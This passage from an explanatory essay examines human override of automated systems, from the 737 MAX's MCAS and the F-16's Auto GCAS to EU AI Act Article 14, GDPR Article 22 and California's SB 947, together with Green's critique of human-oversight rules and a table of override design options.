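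Boeing had already built an easier-to-overrule version of MCAS for an Air Force refuelling tanker. *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, 2020) compares it with the airliner's version. Boeing described the redesigned airliner version in a statement after the Indonesian investigation.

| | Airliner, original | Tanker | Airliner, redesigned |
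|---|---|---|---|
| Sensors used | One at a time | At least two | Two, which must agree |
| Activations | Repeated | One | One per sensor fault |
| How pilots overcome it | Electric trim, then cut-out switches | Pull back on the control column | Use the control column |

The tanker's version responds to what a pilot is likely to do anyway when the nose drops. The original airliner version required the pilot to identify the fault and remember a procedure. Boeing had also made the airliner version more powerful in 2016 by raising its maximum tail movement from 0.6 to 2.5 degrees.

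The committee's Democratic staff wrote the House report, and the NTSB relied on preliminary accident reports, so neither source is a complete account of the causes. The final Indonesian report on the Lion Air crash lists nine contributing factors (Molloy, 2019, *Lion Air Flight 610*). Either a better override or a working sensor might have saved both planes.

### Taking over at the last moment

An F-16 pilot can fly an undamaged plane into the ground after losing consciousness or becoming disoriented. An earlier safety system only warned the pilot to pull up, which can't help a pilot who is unconscious. The warnings also usually came late and were sometimes false, according to Fighter Sweep, a military aviation site.

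In September 2014, the US Air Force began installing the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS). According to its Air Combat Command, the system first prompts the pilot to avoid the ground. If the pilot does nothing, the system rolls the plane upright, pulls it into a steep climb, and then returns control. Defence Blog reports that the pilot can override the system.

Its designers had to satisfy three rules, in this order:

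1. Do no harm.
2. Do not interfere with the pilot.
3. Prevent collisions.

Preventing collisions comes last among the system's priorities because fighter pilots often fly low and fast on purpose, and a system that kept taking control would disrupt their work and could put them in danger. The design paper *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System design, integration, & flight test* also ranks avoiding nuisance warnings above recovering the aircraft. In practice, the system waits until a pilot who intended to pull up would already have done so.

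Uber's engineers also worried about false alarms, and their system also waited before acting. Auto GCAS waits only as long as it can still save the plane by itself, so a pilot who does nothing should survive. But Uber's system waited until it could no longer prevent the crash within its braking limit, and then left the operator 0.2 seconds to respond.

The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* credits the system with saving 11 aircraft and 12 pilots. Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS* gives a more recent count of 12 aircraft and 13 pilots. Thuloweit's *Testers at Edwards meet with Auto GCAS survivor* describes one of the survivors, a trainee who had lost consciousness under high g-forces. A pilot in his condition would probably not have recovered without help.

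The laboratory also says that the system can prevent 98% of crashes in which a pilot flies a working F-16 into the ground, and that such crashes cause 75% of F-16 deaths. If both figures are right, the system could prevent nearly three quarters of F-16 deaths. But the laboratory helped develop the system, and Lockheed Martin makes the plane. A count of rescues also doesn't show how often the system acted unnecessarily, failed to act or was overridden by a pilot who then crashed. An independent comparison of crash rates per flying hour before and after the system arrived would be stronger evidence.

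Auto GCAS's task is easier than a self-driving car's because the ground doesn't move and a climb usually takes the plane away from danger. A self-driving car has to predict what other people will do, and braking hard for a pedestrian who isn't there could cause a crash. Before the Tempe crash, the NTSB counted 37 crashes and incidents involving Uber's test cars in autonomous mode, and in 25 of them another vehicle had hit the test car from behind.

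## What laws require of human override and how it could be structured

The European Union, the United Kingdom and California all have rules requiring organisations to have a person who can overrule their AI. Green (2022), in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, objects that such rules assume people can catch an algorithm's mistakes, which people have seldom shown they can do. The paper also objects that the rules put the blame on the wrong people.

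### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act has the most detailed requirements. Article 14 covers AI that the Act classifies as high-risk, such as systems used in hiring, education and credit scoring. The official text in the European Commission's *Article 14* requires these systems to be designed so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The provider, which makes the system, can build safeguards into it or specify safeguards for the deployer, the organisation that uses it, to put in place. The safeguards must match the system's risks, autonomy and setting.

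The provider must also enable the people who oversee the system to do the following, "as appropriate and proportionate":

- understand what the system can and can't do, so that they can monitor it and notice when something goes wrong;
- remain aware of automation bias;
- interpret the output correctly;
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output;
- stop the system, with a button or something similar, so that it halts in a safe state.

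If a company uses software to rank job applicants, the recruiter should know whether the software often misreads foreign qualifications, and she must be free to interview someone it ranked last.

Article 14 requires the provider to help the recruiter stay aware of automation bias, but it doesn't require anyone to show that this awareness helps her catch more errors. Green cites research in which automation bias persisted even after training and explicit instructions to check the system. A warning on the screen might therefore satisfy this requirement without changing her decisions.

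The important words in the clause on stopping are "safe state". A recruiter can switch off ranking software without endangering anyone. But when the Ethiopian Airlines pilots stopped MCAS with the cut-out switches, the tail was left in a dangerous position. An infusion pump that simply switched off could also harm a patient, so its designers would have to decide what it should do when a nurse stops it.

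Article 14 adds a two-person rule for remote biometric identification, such as matching faces from a street camera against a database. The deployer can't act on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately confirmed it.

A second reviewer helps less if both people make the same mistakes. If each would wrongly confirm 30% of false matches, and their errors were independent, both would confirm only 9%. But they are looking at the same two faces, and the software's false matches are likely to be of people who look alike. If both reviewers are wrong about the same pairs, the figure could be close to 30%.

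EU or national lawmakers can also waive the two-person rule for law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum if they consider it disproportionate. These are among the settings where a false match can do the most harm, because it can lead to an arrest.

None of these requirements applies yet. They were due to take effect in August 2026 for most high-risk systems and a year later for AI built into regulated products. A 2026 amendment, the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed both dates. The law firm Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives the new ones:

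- 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems in fields such as employment, education and biometrics;
- 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that EU safety law already regulates.

### A right to a human decision

Article 22 of the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, already gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects, such as the refusal of a loan. Ireland's Data Protection Commission explains the exceptions in *Your rights in relation to automated decision making, including profiling*. An organisation can automate such a decision if the person has expressly consented, a contract makes it necessary, or the law authorises it. The organisation must then protect the person's interests, which may include letting them ask for a human to intervene.

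Article 14 of the AI Act gives someone inside the organisation the power to override a decision before it does harm, whereas the right to human intervention usually helps only afterwards. Green points out that people have to know about this right, ask for a review and wait for the result while the original decision still applies to them.

Article 22 also has a loophole in the word "solely". An organisation could have an employee approve every output and argue that the decision was not solely automated. British law has replaced Article 22 with provisions that try to prevent this. Under the text in Mishcon de Reya's *Art. 22A GDPR Automated processing and significant decisions*, a decision counts as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement". The text doesn't define "meaningful", but it lists how far the decision relies on profiling as one factor to consider.

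Green found that European and British guidance had suggested counting decisions as solely automated if people agree with the algorithm too often. This is a poor test, because people should often agree with an accurate system. Suppose an AI is right on 95% of yes-or-no decisions, and an official overrides 10% of them at random to look independent. In every 1,000 cases, she would correct about 5 wrong answers and replace about 95 right ones with wrong ones. It would be better to check what she looked at and whether she could have reached a different decision.

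The EU has also considered weakening Article 22. A draft compromise among member states dropped that proposal, according to *The Digital Omnibus*, by the campaign group EDRi.

### Ten seconds to take the wheel

UN Regulation No. 157 covers cars that can keep their lane on a motorway without the driver's constant attention. When such a car signals the driver to resume control, it must keep driving while it waits. If the driver doesn't respond, the car slows to a stop. It must wait at least 10 seconds after the signal before it starts slowing, but it can start immediately if the car or the automated system has a severe failure.

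Ten seconds is much longer than drivers in simulator experiments took on average to take back control, but some who were under no time pressure took more than 20 seconds. Most drivers could therefore have their hands on the wheel in time, though some might not yet understand the traffic around them.

The regulation is more specific than Article 14 because it sets how long a person has to respond and what the machine does if they never do. Regulators can do this more easily for motorway driving than for every high-risk use of AI. Slowing down is usually a reasonable fallback when nobody is in control of a car, but hiring and medicine have no equally obvious one.

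### California's law on firing

On 30 September 2026, California's governor signed SB 947, known as the "No Robo Bosses Act". From 1 July 2027, employers in the state can't rely solely on an automated system to discipline or fire an employee.

The full text in GovBuddy's *SB 947* (2026) also covers employers who rely "primarily" on such a system. They must have a human corroborate the decision, using the data behind the output or other evidence such as personnel files, the employee's work or witness interviews. If the reviewer can't corroborate the output, or finds it inaccurate, incomplete or misleading, the employer can't use it for the decision.

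Suppose warehouse software flags a worker as too slow, and a manager discovers that the worker's scanner was broken for two days. The flag is misleading, so the company can't use it to fire the worker. The company also can't use the flag if the manager never looks into it, so the law requires the manager's approval rather than just allowing a veto.

But asking someone to "corroborate" a decision invites them to look for supporting evidence. The radiologists and students who saw an AI's answer first often moved towards it, even when it was wrong. A manager who checks only the data the system used might also repeat its mistake. The warehouse manager would get a more independent view by judging the worker's performance from other records before seeing the software's output, but the law doesn't require this.

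The employee receives a written notice that the employer relied primarily on an automated system and that a human corroborated the output. Employees can also request a description of the data about them that the system used. But the notice arrives with the decision, so an employee may learn about an error only after losing their job.

National Law Review's *California's 'No Robo Bosses Act'* notes that the law doesn't define "primarily relies", which leaves courts to decide when a human check is required. The penalty is $500 per violation. But in a case over the human check, once it is clear that the employer used an automated system, the employer must prove that it didn't rely primarily on the system or that it followed the rules.

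California's governor vetoed a broader bill in 2025. According to National Law Review's *The Robots Are Here! California Enacts AI Restrictions For the Workplace*, the bill would also have covered hiring and promotions, and protected contractors as well as employees.

California's new laws also protect some people who want to overrule an AI. *California’s nation-leading AI framework just got stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) describes a measure that lets doctors and other licensed providers use their own judgement when AI helps with patient care. This could matter in a hospital where managers urge staff to follow the AI's advice.

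### Green's objection

Green surveyed 41 laws, bills and policy documents on how people should oversee the algorithms governments use. Twenty restricted decisions made solely by machines, 14 emphasised human discretion, and seven required human involvement to be "meaningful". He argues that all three approaches depend on people being able to judge an algorithm's output, and that most research suggests they can't do so reliably.

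He cites London police who used live facial recognition and judged its matches to be correct three times as often as they were. American judges often overrode risk scores, but frequently to detain people whose scores supported release. He also cites experiments in which explanations made people trust wrong advice more. He attributes these failures to the problem Bainbridge described, that people are asked to check a machine that is supposed to outperform them.

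Courts can have the same misplaced confidence. In *State v. Loomis*, the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to consult a risk score called COMPAS when sentencing, as long as they used their own discretion. The court upheld Loomis's sentence because the lower court would have imposed the same sentence without the score. Green considers this contradictory, because a score that never changes a sentence is useless, and if it can change one, the court should ask whether it is good enough to do so.

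His other objection concerns blame. Detroit police arrested an innocent Black man after a false facial recognition match. The companies behind the technology blamed the officers, and the police chief said the investigation had failed, not the software. The department disciplined the detective and the commanding officer. But the chief had admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time. The officers should have investigated more carefully, but they hadn't chosen to use such an unreliable system.

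In the Tempe crash, too, investigators named the operator's inattention as the probable cause, although Uber had removed safeguards that might have made up for it.

Later evidence supports part of Green's argument. Most of the bail judges in the study by Angelova and colleagues did worse than the algorithm. However, as Green acknowledges, the hotline staff in Allegheny County caught many cases that the software had underrated. The quiz teams also did far better than their AIs. The claim that people can't oversee algorithms is therefore too general. A fairer claim is that lawmakers can't assume people will be able to oversee a particular system, which is enough to justify testing whether they can first.

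### Justify the system and test the people

Green proposes that before an agency uses an algorithm for important decisions, it should have to show in a written report that the system is suitable and that the planned oversight works. A public body would review the report, and the agency couldn't use the system without approval.

The report would begin with whether the use is acceptable at all. Green gives police facial recognition as an example that he would ban, because greater accuracy wouldn't remove his objection to mass surveillance. For other uses, the right role for the algorithm would depend on how reliable it is and how much the decision requires individual judgement:

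| | Decision needs little individual judgement | Decision needs a lot |
|---|---|---|
| Unreliable algorithm | Mainly or only humans decide | Only humans decide |
| Reliable algorithm | Mainly or only the algorithm decides | Mainly or only humans decide |

The algorithm could help in the two cells marked "mainly or only humans" if careful tests showed a benefit. Green thinks that too much human involvement could make results worse when the algorithm is reliable and the decision is routine.

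If people are to work with the algorithm, the agency would test the two together. Green suggests starting with experiments on lay people, which are quick and cheap, and then testing the staff who would use the system. After adoption, the agency would keep monitoring how staff use it, for example by checking whether they override it more often for one racial group than another.

Green cites Cambridge, Massachusetts, as an example of public review, where city departments must report on any surveillance technology they want to use. The City Council discusses the report at a public meeting before approving or rejecting the plan.

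Testing oversight is harder than checking that an override button works. The position paper *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) describes methods ranging from simple checklists to expensive studies of whether oversight is effective. A checklist can confirm that staff have had training and are allowed to disagree with the AI, but only a study can show whether they disagree when they should.

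Such a study needs many cases in which the AI is wrong, but an accurate AI makes few errors. If it is wrong 5% of the time, 1,000 ordinary cases contain about 50 errors. If staff caught half of those, their true correct rejection rate could plausibly be from 36% to 64%. The agency could add more errors to the test, but staff who kept seeing mistakes might become more careful than they would be at work.

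### The case for individual override

The specialists quoted in IAPP's *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs* support human oversight but don't expect it to catch every error. They say it works only if the overseer has enough training and authority. Article 14 treats oversight as particularly useful for risks that remain after an organisation has met the Act's other requirements. This answers the charge that the law uses a human to excuse a bad system. But Article 14 doesn't require anyone to test the human and the system together, which is Green's complaint.

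A stronger argument for individual override is that a system can go wrong after passing every test. In Allegheny County, when a software fault distorted the score, hotline staff could open the original records and disagree with it. Institutional review before adoption can't replace someone who can notice a new fault, but it could check that this person has the information and time to do so.

Other supporters base their case more on rights than on accuracy. Someone who may lose a job or their freedom could reasonably want a person to consider their circumstances, even if an algorithm makes fewer mistakes on average. Experiments on accuracy can't settle whether people are entitled to this. Green accepts much of the argument, since he would leave decisions that need a lot of individual judgement mainly or entirely to humans. But a reviewer who approves everything doesn't consider anyone's circumstances,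 so evidence about how reviewers behave still matters to people who care mainly about rights.

Tsamados, Floridi and Taddeo (2024), in *Human control of AI systems*, share Green's doubts about supervision but reach a different conclusion, that people control modern AI better when they work closely with it than when they only supervise it. One of their examples is the American Patriot missile system, which has fired on friendly forces. The US Army admitted that Patriot operators commonly lost track of what was in the air and that training standards were missing. The paper supports its conclusion with theory and examples from defence, not with an experiment comparing the two approaches.

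Lawmakers could require a human to review AI output and still hold the organisation responsible. California's firing law, for example, fines the employer, not the manager who reviewed the output. The employer could still punish that manager privately, as Detroit's police department did with its officers, so reviewers might also need protection.

### Choosing the terms of an override

Most of these laws leave organisations much freedom in arranging an override. Three levels of Sheridan and Verplank's scale of automation, which Tsamados and colleagues reproduce, differ in when a person could override the computer. At level 5, the computer acts only if a human approves. At level 6, it tells the human early enough for them to stop it. At level 7, it does the whole job and tells the human afterwards. California's firing law resembles level 5, while a review requested under Article 22 usually comes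 after level 7. Article 14 allows different arrangements, as long as they suit the risk.

The table gives one or two options for each choice, with the best available evidence. Most of that evidence comes from a single kind of work, so it may not apply to other kinds.

| Choice | For | Against | Strongest evidence | Rests on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who may override: the person handling the case | May know facts that the system lacks | May give those facts the wrong weight | Hotline staff caught many underrated cases, but 90% of bail judges did worse than the algorithm | Mixed evidence, and rights where the law promises a human decision |
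| Who may override: a second person, if the first disagrees with the AI | Adds an independent view | Takes more staff time | More accurate than ordinary AI advice in all ten datasets, though nobody worked in these teams | Evidence |
| At what point: before the decision takes effect | Can prevent harm | Delays routine work and may tire people | Users approved nearly all of Claude Code's requests, which could reflect fatigue or safe requests | Judgement |
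| Within what bounds: small adjustments only | Limits the damage from a bad override | Prevents large corrections | People who could adjust a forecasting model used it more and forecast better | Evidence, for numerical estimates |
| With what reason recorded: a written reason for each override | Gives reviewers something to learn from | Makes agreeing easier than disagreeing | No direct test; Green lists it among the measures that researchers should evaluate | Judgement |
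| Reviewed by whom: independent experts who check a sample | Can show which overrides helped | Costs money, and the right answer may be unknown | Reviewers approved 92% of overrides of allergy alerts but only 12% for kidney alerts | Evidence that review is informative, and judgement that it improves decisions |
| If nobody acts: the system moves to the safest state it can reach | Protects people when the overseer is absent or distracted | An unnecessary stop can do harm | Lockheed Martin credits the F-16's automatic recovery system with saving 13 pilots | Judgement about the harms, supported by accident records |

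Allegheny County requires a supervisor's approval before staff can close a case marked for mandatory investigation. The supervisor can stop a bad override before it does harm, which review after the event cannot do. But if only overrides need approval, staff may accept a wrong score to avoid the trouble of seeking it. Independent reviewers who check decisions afterwards can also examine cases where staff agreed with the score, which is the only way to find the errors that staff let through.

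These choices also affect each other. Suppose a benefits office uses an algorithm to stop payments, and its decisions take effect unless an official objects in writing within a day. A busy official can agree by doing nothing but has to write an objection to disagree, so both rules encourage her to agree. She would have less incentive to do so if payments continued until she approved the decision, and if she had to give reasons for her objections and for a random sample of her approvals. The office would then need more staff time and would pay some people who weren't entitled to the money. Experiments could estimate those costs, but someone would still have to decide how many wrong payments to accept to avoid cutting off a person who needs the money.
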